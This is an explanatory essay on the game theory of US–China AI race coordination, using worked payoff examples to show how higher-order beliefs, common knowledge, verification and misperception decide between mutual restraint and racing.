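# Higher-order beliefs and common knowledge in AI race coordination

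## Racing, restraint and layers of belief

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and companies in both countries hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to follow soon after. In an AI race, both governments pursue such systems as fast as they can, each largely because it expects the other to. Whether a race happens depends on the technology, what each government wants, what each believes about the other, and what each believes the other believes. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, call beliefs about beliefs higher-order beliefs.

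The simplest way to start is to treat each government as one person with settled aims and a single choice to make. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states this way. It leaves out all other countries because so few have the computing power and talent that superintelligence would require.

Racing means developing advanced AI as fast as possible. A government can race without running the laboratories itself, by removing rules that slow its companies down and helping them get computing power. Safety work tends to suffer, because careful testing takes time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn of a race to the bottom on safety practices and their regulation. In the model that Roussel and colleagues use, a racing state keeps to standard precautions and runs a 15% risk of catastrophe.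 That figure is a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers.

Restraint means holding back to a pace or limit, strict or mild, that both sides could accept. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a strict limit. States would prohibit training runs (the long computations in which an AI model learns from data) above a set size, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that would make the size limit useless. Each state would let the others check its compliance. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations, and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that such an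 agreement would stop work on frontier capabilities but let people keep using existing models.

A milder version might only slow development or require particular safety techniques, but Barnett argues that even this would take much the same monitoring. Patell and Guest (2026) use "restraint" differently in *Demonstrating Restraint*, to mean a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it had AI that would let it do so. That is a promise about using AI, whereas restraint in a race concerns building it.

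Both governments could have selfish reasons to want joint restraint. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to AGI. The other side may win. The race may lead to war, by speeding up military automation and leaving each side unsure how strong the other is or soon will be. And people may lose control of the AI, a disaster for winner and loser alike. But a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, as Barnett notes, and it may not escape these dangers, since a rival can still create them.

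Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example of how far this fear can push a government. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one. If they don't, they see a 20% chance that China will, which they regard as equally bad whether or not China keeps control of it. A government that cares above all about its own survival will then build. If the officials instead put the chance that China will build one at 5%, they would not build, even though their values are the same.

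### A game with two stable outcomes

A small game shows how confident each side has to be. Each government chooses to restrain or race without seeing the other's choice. The numbers are payoffs, and each government prefers a higher payoff for itself.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 4, China 4 | US 0, China 3 |
| **US races** | US 3, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

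These payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Joint restraint is worth 4 because it avoids most of the danger. Racing while the rival holds back is worth 3, because the racer wins but may not be able to control what it has built. If both race, each gets 2, since they face all the hazards and neither is assured of a lead. Holding back while the other races is worst, at 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

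Let p be the probability, in the US government's judgment, that China will restrain. If the US restrains, it gets 4 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages 4p. If it races, it gets 3 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 − p. Restraint is worth choosing when

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p)

The right-hand side simplifies to p + 2, so the condition is 3p ≥ 2, or p ≥ 2/3. The restraint threshold is therefore 2/3, and it is the same for China because the game is symmetrical. A government that is 80% sure its rival will hold back expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing, so it restrains. At 60% it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it thinks its rival will probably hold back and would much prefer that both did.

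Katzke and Futerman argue that the threshold, the confidence a state needs, falls as the gap in payoff between joint restraint and a joint race widens. The example supports this, since cutting the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1 lowers the threshold to 1/2. They infer that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still make cooperation possible. But a graver view of AI can also raise the threshold. If the payoff of a joint race stays at 2 but officials think that holding back alone would be ruinous, with a payoff of −2 instead of the table's 0, the threshold rises to 4/5. Katzke and Futerman's inference therefore depends on whether officials' fear of the race itself grows more than their fear of losing it.

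An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. This game has two, leaving aside strategies that involve choosing at random. If both governments choose restraint, one that switched to racing would lower its payoff from 4 to 3. If both race, one that switched to restraint would lower its payoff from 2 to 0. If one races and the other holds back, either would gain by switching, so that outcome isn't stable. Roussel and colleagues note that this kind of analysis identifies the stable outcomes but doesn't predict which one the players will reach.

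Both governments prefer joint restraint, but racing is safer. A government that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the odds at even, expects a payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing. In a symmetrical game like this one, game theorists call the equilibrium that wins this even-odds comparison risk-dominant, and here it is the joint race. Racing is the better choice whenever a government sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will race.

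### Beliefs about beliefs

If China's payoffs are the ones in the table, China will restrain only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the United States will too. To arrive at a value for p, American officials therefore have to estimate how likely Chinese officials think US restraint is. Suppose they are certain that China would like joint restraint, but see only a 60% chance that China trusts the United States enough to hold back. Then p is 0.6 and the US races, even though neither government is hostile or wants a race.

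The levels have names:

- A first-order belief is about the other side. The US thinks that China will restrain.
- A second-order belief is about what the other side believes. The US thinks that China expects the US to restrain.
- A third-order belief goes one step further up. The US thinks that China thinks that the US expects China to restrain.

Each government will show restraint only if it expects the other to do the same. To expect that, it must also think that the other expects restraint from it. This chain of expectations has no natural end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces it for two people trying to meet, reaching fifth-order expectations before adding "and so on".

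An everyday example makes the levels of belief easier to distinguish. In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) imagines two co-workers riding home on a packed bus, one near the front door and one near the back. A mutual acquaintance on the pavement shouts an invitation to join him for a drink. Each would enjoy the drink but mainly wants the other's company, so each wants to get off only if the other does. The doors are open, and they have to decide without being able to talk to each other.

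If the rider at the back hears the shout but can't tell whether the other rider heard it, they stay on. Now suppose the rider at the back sees the other look up and search the crowd, but can't tell whether the search succeeded. The rider at the back knows that the other heard, but still stays on because the other may not know that both of them heard. If their eyes meet, the doubt goes away at every level, because each sees that the other heard and that the other sees this too.

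In the middle case, the riders have mutual knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact but some may not know that the others know it. Eye contact creates common knowledge, a much stronger condition in which everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Chwe also assigns payoffs to the riders' choices. Having the drink together is worth 6 to each rider, staying on the bus is worth 4 whatever the other does, and getting off alone is worth 0. If the other rider gets off with probability p, getting off is at least as good as staying on when 6p ≥ 4, which happens to give the same threshold of 2/3 as the race. Suppose the rider at the front is facing away, and each rider is as likely to be asleep as awake. The front rider hears the shout but can't see whether the other is awake, so the front rider expects at most 3 from getting off and stays on.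 The rider at the back can see that the front rider is awake and has heard, but also that the front rider is facing away. The back rider therefore expects the front rider to stay on, and stays on too.

Both riders wanted the drink and heard the invitation, and one even knew that both had heard. They missed the drink because the front rider lacked a piece of first-order information and the other rider knew that.

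Even if the riders had made eye contact, they might not have got off for the drink. Staying on would still be an equilibrium, since a rider who expects the other to stay has no reason to get off. Similarly, if the two governments have common knowledge that both would prefer joint restraint, joint restraint and joint racing both remain equilibria. To settle on restraint, they would need something close to common knowledge that both will in fact restrain themselves. Shared expectations can also lead to racing. If each government is sure that the other will race, and sure that the other expects the same of it, racing is its best reply, so both race as expected.

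### A government is not one mind

Diplomats, generals and intelligence analysts in the same government disagree about a rival, so a phrase like "the US thinks" has to stand for the view of whoever makes the decision. This shorthand is less reliable for second-order beliefs, because American officials must guess which Chinese officials matter and then what those officials think of the United States.

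Patell and Guest point out that standard models of signalling between states assume that a state's underlying aims stay fixed, but in reality new people take office and those who remain can come to want different things. They call this the type shift problem. A well-founded belief about one administration's restraint may therefore be a poor guide to the next one's.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that companies seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI in the United States. A president who wanted restraint would therefore need these companies to cooperate. But a rival may not distinguish between the companies and the government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers regarded AlphaGo, a Go-playing system from Google-owned DeepMind. Those researchers treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese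 leaders reason the same way, one company's rapid AI development could lower their estimate of American restraint, whatever the White House intended.

Katzke and Futerman also assume that states are rational and well informed about superintelligence. They take this assumption from people who argue for racing, to answer them on their own terms, and do not defend it. But officials act on the payoffs they perceive. A government that gave little thought to losing control of AI might value a solo win at 5 instead of 3, which would put it above joint restraint. It would then race regardless of how much it trusted the other side.

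## When beliefs can decide whether there is a race

Trust matters only to a government that would hold back if it knew its rival would too. If a government valued racing alone at 5 instead of 3, with every other payoff in the example unchanged, it would race even if it knew its rival would hold back.

Restraint still brings it 4p on average, but racing now brings 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. Restraint would be worth choosing only if p were at least 2, which is impossible for a probability. Racing is now a dominant strategy, the better choice whatever the government believes the other will do. If both governments have these payoffs, both race and get 2 each, when joint restraint would have given them 4 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance can't prevent the race because each government does better by racing even if it is certain the other will show restraint.

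The restraint threshold rises as the payoff from racing alone increases from 3 towards 5. If that payoff is 3.5, a government must be 80% sure that its rival will hold back, and at 3.8 it must be about 91% sure. At 4 it must be certain, and above 4 even certainty is not enough. A government whose payoff is just below 4 is in an assurance game but will very rarely be confident enough to hold back.

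### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out where this line falls. They wrote it for RAND, the American research organisation where two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI whatever they choose, so restraint in this model means a safer pace and never a halt. The model has four parameters:

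- A is the value of developing AGI first.
- B is the value of coming second and adopting what the other country developed.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first against one that accelerates. It lies between 0 and 1/2.

Two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of coming first. One country's expected payoffs are therefore:

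| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Against a rival that keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. Acceleration is therefore dominant, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, when

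(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When c is larger, the best reply to others keeping the baseline pace is to keep it too. This is an assurance game, though Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game.

Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 1/4. Joint restraint gives an expected payoff of 6, and accelerating alone adds 2 before subtracting the shared cost c. If c is 1, the lone accelerator expects 7, so it prefers to accelerate. If c is 3, it expects only 5, so it would rather match its rival's restraint.

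In the right-hand column of the table, by contrast, both entries contain −c, so c cancels when they are compared. Accelerating is therefore the best reply to an accelerating rival, however great the danger is. Danger can add an equilibrium in which both sides show restraint, but the one in which both accelerate remains. Greater danger does reduce the trust needed for restraint. The restraint threshold is (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which falls from 2/3 when c is 3 to 1/2 when c is 4.

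Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of AGI's global risks. They add that the United States and China would need to share information and verify each other's commitments. This advice is sensible, but only part of it comes from the model. In the model, both countries see the same benefits and risks, so neither can doubt the other's view of c. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions and incomplete information among possible additions for future work.

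### More than one round

Governments can revise their AI policies, so Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. In each round without AGI, both receive interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. The countries can then sustain restraint even where the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, provided that a country's interim returns are higher when both keep to the baseline pace than when it accelerates alone.

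Restraint is harder to sustain when both sides think AGI is near, because the baseline must then be better by a larger margin. In the example with c = 1, accelerating alone has a net advantage of 1 if AGI arrives. If each country sticks to one pace throughout and each round has a 90% chance of passing without AGI, the baseline must return about 0.11 more per round. If that chance is 50%, it must return 1 more, and at 20% it must return 4 more.

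It isn't obvious why going slower would bring higher returns, given how much money there is in more capable AI. A second version of the model needs a weaker assumption. In this version, both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If AGI is far enough away, both keep to the baseline as long as the interim returns are higher when both go slowly than when both accelerate.

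Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, is more pessimistic about repeated play. He models the United States and China in a series of games, starting with a single round in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. He then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come with AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear once he includes accumulating risks such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend.

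The two RAND papers don't flatly contradict each other on repetition, because sabotage and acceleration are different choices. In both, shared danger is what could make cooperation possible.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, argues that shared danger may already be large enough. In its model, both sides get zero if neither builds superintelligence. A winner that keeps control of its AI gains W at the loser's expense. If the winner loses control, both sides suffer a catastrophe of size D. Building alone is then worse than joint restraint when the probability of catastrophe is above

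W / (W + D)

The line is at 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued online that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. In this model, Ash's claim is true only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than victory is good.

According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. But they run companies, and a president or general secretary may see much less danger.

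Crossing the line makes an agreement possible but not easy. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a government that sees exactly a 10% risk of catastrophe would have to be certain of its rival's restraint. At 12% it would need to be 81% sure, and at 20% only 44% sure. The post is right that the pain of losing to the rival doesn't affect whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much trust restraint requires. If defeat is four times as bad as victory is good, a government that sees a 20% risk would need to be 67% sure instead of 44%. Ash's fear of defeat could therefore lead to a race even in an assurance game.

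Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the catastrophe deters no one once a race is under way. In Tan's scenario, two states are close to AGI and each must decide whether to deploy first. The leader incurs a cost and takes the whole prize if the AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, both states suffer the same catastrophe.

Suppose the prize is worth 60, deployment costs 10, the AI has an even chance of being safe, and ruin costs 100. The leader expects half of 60, minus half of 100, minus 10, which is −30. The follower expects −50, because it gets no prize and shares the ruin. So each state would rather deploy first, at an expected loss, than wait for the other to do it. If ruin costs 1,000, the figures are −480 and −500, and the advantage of going first is still 20. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states prefer to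 deploy first at an expected loss the suicide region. It runs from 20 to 120 when ruin costs 100, and from 20 to 1,020 when ruin costs 1,000.

Both states would be better off if neither deployed, but Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. He notes that his model differs in this from that of Abraham and colleagues, which covers the choice before a race begins. Tan in effect sets p to zero, and ruin cancels out in his model for the same reason that c drops out of the right-hand column of their table.

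A Lowy Institute article describes Washington and Beijing as already in the suicide region, aware that the technology is unsafe but each more afraid that the other will get it first. Even if that is accurate, the race may be an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments in an assurance game would also race if each expected the other to keep racing, but unlike those in a prisoner's dilemma, they would stop if each could be convinced that the other would stop too.

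The cancellation also depends on the danger being the same whoever gets there first. Roussel and colleagues assume instead that a state which holds back may still win, and that it would then build safely. Its restraint therefore makes everyone safer even if the rival races. For evenly matched states with a winner-takes-all prize and little technological uncertainty, their formulas give three ranges:

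- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, racing is the only stable outcome.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, joint restraint and a joint race are both stable. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust.
- Above about 8.9 times, each state holds back whatever the other does.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so the leader can reduce it by pausing. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is moderate, racing and pacing (slowing down to let safety research catch up) are both equilibria, and when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. They think their results might also apply to the United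 States and China.

Unequal danger can also encourage racing. Tan shows that if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, a worse catastrophe becomes a stronger reason to go first. If a state gives its own AI a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's 50%, that difference adds 20 to the value of leading when a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, and 200 when it would mean a loss of 1,000.

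### What moves a government from one game to the other

If officials see very little danger, they may not face a dilemma, because joint restraint would look worse to them than joint unsafe development. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe development gives a higher payoff in every round, and two unsafe players do better than two safe ones unless the maximum risk is above about 13%.

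Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly perceive the danger, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up from 2023. This is decent evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government fears losing control more than it values winning. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

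How much the winner stands to gain matters as much. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that losing would be far less frightening if AI gave the winner no decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman think such an advantage would require a very sudden leap in military capability and a way to defeat nuclear deterrents. Some analysts think AI could defeat those deterrents by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, but the political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Rendall and colleagues note that other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, cutting the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the threshold at which joint restraint becomes stable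 from about 1.6 to 0.8.

Katzke and Futerman add that people would also be most likely to lose control during a sudden leap. If they are right, the danger grows with the prize, and anyone who argues for racing because the prize is enormous must also accept a larger c. Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the danger as independent, but acknowledge that a link between them could change each side's strategy.

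The incentive to cheat also depends on whether a rival would notice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, thinks any arms-control arrangement would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy. The payoff of 5 for racing alone assumes that the other side keeps holding back. If it found out in time and raced too, both would get 2. With an even chance of that, secret racing is worth 3.5 on average, which is less than the 4 from joint restraint. The restrained side's average rises from 0 to 1, and the restraint threshold is again 2/3. Any chance of timely detection above one in three turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

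Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time, because a firm that breaks away can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) also warns that the emergence of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable. Where racing alone is worth less than joint restraint to begin with, secrecy makes each side less sure of the other but doesn't create a temptation to cheat.

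### Each side may see a different game

The United States and China may disagree about any of these quantities. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may be focusing on developing frontier models and China on spreading them through its economy. A government that expects to do well from adopting AI would see a smaller gap between A and B, and so less reason to accelerate.

Whether a developer is ahead or behind also matters. In the world Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the frontrunner is likely to win anyway and pauses for fear of catastrophe. The laggard races because it sees the pause as a chance to overtake. More trust would not help, because the laggard is already sure the frontrunner will hold back.

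Now suppose the United States gets 5 for racing alone, while China still gets the original 3. The United States races whatever it believes. China would hold back if it expected the United States to do the same, but it knows the United States will race, so it races too and gets 2 rather than 0. Only the United States has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but both countries race.

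## How mistaken beliefs about beliefs defeat restraint

In that last example China was right to race, because it knew that the United States would race whatever happened. Governments rarely know that much about a rival, so they must guess which of two types they face. A conditional restrainer has the payoffs of the assurance game and will hold back if it is confident enough that the other side will. A committed racer has payoffs like those of the prisoner's dilemma and races whatever it expects. Two conditional restrainers can still race, even if each judges the other's aims correctly.

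### A worked example

Take two governments, A and B (the letters no longer stand for the prizes in the RAND model). Both are conditional restrainers with the original payoffs, so each needs to be two-thirds sure that the other will hold back. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B is a conditional restrainer. But a conditional restrainer will still race if it distrusts its rival, so 80% is only an upper limit on p, A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back, which may be below the two-thirds A needs.

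Suppose B sees only a 60% chance that A is a conditional restrainer. Even if B assumes that every conditional restrainer would hold back, 60% is below B's threshold, so B races. If A knows B's estimate, A can predict this. A still thinks B probably prefers joint restraint, but A's p is now zero, so A races too and both get 2.

Now suppose B trusts A more than A realises. B puts the chance at 80%, but A believes B puts it at 60%. A follows the same reasoning, expects B to race, and so races. A is wrong only about B's opinion of A, which is a second-order error. Neither government is wrong about the other's aims.

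B doesn't know that A has misread it. Its 80% confidence is enough for it to hold back, so it gets 0, while A gets 3 instead of the 4 it would have got from joint restraint. B will then probably conclude that A was always committed to racing, so by acting on its mistake about B's distrust, A will have made B distrust it.

The error can also occur one level higher. This time A knows that B's estimate is 80%, but B thinks A believes it is 60%. B therefore expects A to race out of fear, so B races, while A holds back and gets 0. B's mistake is about what A thinks B thinks of A, so it is a third-order error. A mistake at any higher level can lead to a race in the same way.

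| | B's estimate that A is a conditional restrainer | What A thinks B's estimate is | What B thinks A thinks it is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B distrusts A** | 60% | 60% | Makes no difference | Both race |
| **A underrates B's trust** | 80% | 60% | 80% | A races, B restrains |
| **B thinks A underrates its trust** | 80% | 80% | 60% | A restrains, B races |
| **No errors** | 80% | 80% | 80% | Both restrain or both race |

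The bottom row has two possible results because joint racing remains an equilibrium even if both estimates are 80% and this is common knowledge. Each government holds back only if it also expects conditional restrainers to hold back.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) distinguish three problems in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*. Mistrust is uncertainty about what a rival wants or can do, such as B's doubt about A. Misperception is a faulty view of what the rival has done. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has seen or how much it trusts you, such as A's mistake about B's trust. Their simplest model has two types of player much like those here, and each side's level of mistrust is common knowledge. If either side's mistrust is high enough, both take the hostile action in the only equilibrium. With the payoffs used here, that happens when either side thinks there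 is more than a one-in-three chance that the other is a committed racer.

They use Taiwan as an example of misunderstanding. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in 2022, most Americans thought the trip was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a significant escalation. When China's defence minister vowed to "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded, Americans took this as an escalation, but the Chinese side maintained that he had only restated its position.

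### Schelling and the burglar

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether fear of the other side's fear could start a war on its own. A later edition of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* gives the full argument (Schelling, 1980). He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think that Schelling wants to shoot, or that Schelling thinks the burglar wants to shoot, and so on. Either of them may then fire first for fear that the other will shoot in self-defence.

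Schelling rejects the method of estimating these fears separately and then combining them. The method takes the chance that the other side wants to attack, the chance that it thinks you do, the chance that it thinks you think it does, and so on. If each chance is 10%, three levels give a total of about 27% and ten levels about 65%. Schelling objects that the method has no way to generate the later numbers. Each one is a separate guess, and the series can go only as far as a player has the time and "intellectual stamina" to take it.

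In one model of surprise attack, peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality, accident or a hidden preference for war, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 20% on each side, choosing to hold fire is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither side chooses to attack. If one side's chance rises to 80% while the other's stays at 20%, the other expects −0.14 from choosing to hold fire and 0.1 from attacking, so it attacks. The first side expects this and attacks too.

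In this game, fear of the other side's fear either leaves a 20% risk at 20% or raises it to certainty. If both sides can see that the basic risks are too small to justify an attack, neither has any reason to worry about the other's fear.

For an AI race, this means that higher-order errors cause harm when governments can't see each other's estimates. Schelling deliberately makes the basic risks visible to the players to avoid an endless series of guesses. He also assumes that players who both rank peace first will choose it, though he admits that this is questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack. In the race example, this assumption rules out the joint race.

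Schelling describes how fear can build gradually. A nervous householder and a burglar each become more likely to shoot as the other looks more nervous. A committee whose members have different breaking points becomes more likely to vote for an attack as the threat grows. The same kind of buildup can happen even with a perfectly calm government if it relies on an imperfect warning system. As it fears an attack more, it accepts weaker evidence that one has begun. That makes a false alarm more likely, which gives the other side a reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

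A government watching for a secret AI project would face a similar trade-off. If its analysts need less evidence to conclude that the rival has broken an agreement, they will miss fewer real breaches but report more false ones. Schelling suggests that a richer side might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, because the enemy's false alarms hurt it too.

### Failing to see that you look threatening

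*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the problem that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Leaders who don't notice this make two linked mistakes, which the political scientist Robert Jervis calls failures of empathy. They assume that the rival knows their intentions are defensive. So when it responds with its own build-up, they conclude that the rival must be aggressive, because an innocent country would have had nothing to fear.

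Jervis takes an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally asked whether only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed and said that any country that thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." If the Soviet Union had objected out of fear, Acheson would have taken the objection as a sign of guilt.

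In the worked example, A raced because it thought B trusted it less than B really did. Acheson made the opposite mistake, overestimating the other side's trust, which is just as damaging. Suppose A believes that B sees a 90% chance that A is a conditional restrainer, but B actually puts it at 60%. B races because it is afraid. A has ruled out fear, so it concludes that B is a committed racer and will keep racing. American officials who regard their own AI programme as obviously defensive could misread Chinese acceleration in this way, and Chinese officials could misread American acceleration in the same way.

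Mistaken beliefs about a rival are central to the spiral model, which Jervis contrasted with a deterrence model in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the two models rest on opposite misperceptions. In a spiral, a state gets tough with a rival that is only frightened, and so frightens it more. When deterrence fails, a state conciliates a rival that really is aggressive, and so encourages it. Jervis thinks the British made the second mistake with Hitler, partly because they believed that needless hostility had led to the First World War. So understanding the spiral model does not protect leaders against a rival that is committed to racing, and may even make them slower to recognise one.

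Jervis also sees that to reassure the other side, a state should convince it both that the state plans to cooperate and that it expects cooperation in return. When Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba, he told John F. Kennedy that the Soviets understood perfectly well that they could not successfully attack the United States, so Kennedy had no need to consider striking first. Khrushchev was describing his own beliefs to change what Kennedy thought they were. But Jervis adds that a state which seems to have no choice except to cooperate invites the other side to demand more.

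Spirals can occur without misperception. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of, and defines it as any conflict that feeds on itself. In the first of his three types, a state protects itself in ways it knows will endanger others. A better understanding of how they look from abroad would not stop such a state's leaders.

### How often is a race a tragedy?

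Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, showed that spirals can happen without any psychological failing. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), trust is a state's estimate of the chance that its rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A state cooperates only if its trust is high enough. If it suspects that the rival will act aggressively whatever happens, it acts aggressively too, even when both sides very probably prefer peace. Kydd assumes that states are rational and learn sensibly from what they see, but they still end up in conflict because they can't observe each other's motives.

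But he concludes, in a passage Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote, that tragic spirals, those between states that only want security, are probably a small share of the conflicts we see, especially as information improves. A rough count shows how this could be true. Suppose 80% of governments are conditional restrainers and rivals are paired at random. Both are conditional restrainers in 64% of pairs, and at least one is a committed racer in the other 36%. If a quarter of the pairs of conditional restrainers race by mistake, then somebody races in 52 of every 100 pairs, and 16 of those 52 races, or about 31%, are tragic. If better information cuts the mistakes to one in sixteen of the restrainer pairs, the tragic share falls to 10%.

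When two governments are racing, there is a serious possibility that at least one of them has aggressive aims. Kydd argues that in the early Cold War, a security-minded United States faced a Soviet Union that may well have wanted to expand, and that American suspicion was mostly justified.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky think Kydd is too reassuring about tragic conflicts. His result comes from a game that the two sides play once. When they play repeatedly, tragic conflict can remain fairly likely even as the chance of misperceiving any single action shrinks towards zero. The outcome depends on whether each side knows what the other has seen. Suppose B holds back in some year, but A's intelligence service wrongly reports that B is racing, and A responds by racing. If B knows about the false report, it can recognize A's racing as a response to it. If B doesn't know, A's racing looks unprovoked. B races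 in turn, and A takes this as proof that the original report was right. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's models, the two sides eventually return to cooperation after errors that both can see, but private errors can leave them in permanent conflict.

An AI race looks more like the repeated version, and much of what governments most want to know about happens inside private laboratories. Kydd's point about committed racers still applies, but we have less reason to expect good information to keep the tragic cases rare.

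### Pluralistic ignorance

Sometimes two governments both want joint restraint, but each thinks the other doesn't. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, where most members of a group privately hold one view but each thinks the others hold a different one. In the usual example, nobody understands a lecture, but each student keeps quiet because the others are silent and so seem to be following.

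Racing can hide a preference for restraint, just as silence can hide confusion. Suppose A and B are both conditional restrainers, but each sees only a 30% chance that the other is. Both race, and each can then cite the other's racing as evidence that it isn't a conditional restrainer, but this evidence is weak. If A thinks a conditional restrainer in B's position had a 50% chance of racing anyway, seeing B race should lower A's estimate only from 30% to about 18%. If A realises that any government as distrustful as B would certainly have raced, its estimate shouldn't change. A knows that it is itself racing out of fear, so it has good reason to consider whether B is too. The failures of empathy that Jervis describes help explain why it might not.

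Two governments may each be willing to hold back if the other does, but race because they are mistaken about each other's beliefs. Outsiders can't easily distinguish this from real hostility, because in both cases the governments race and blame each other. But only governments that are both willing to hold back on this condition could stop racing if they learned the truth.

If A's spies discover that B is a conditional restrainer, A becomes certain of B's type. But B still sees only a 30% chance that A is one, so B will race and A has to race as well. The discovery helps only if B also learns that A is a conditional restrainer, and A knows that B has learned it. Announcing a preference for restraint may not achieve this, since a committed racer would announce the same thing. Kydd's answer is a costly signal, an act that a conditional restrainer would find worth doing and a committed racer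 would not.

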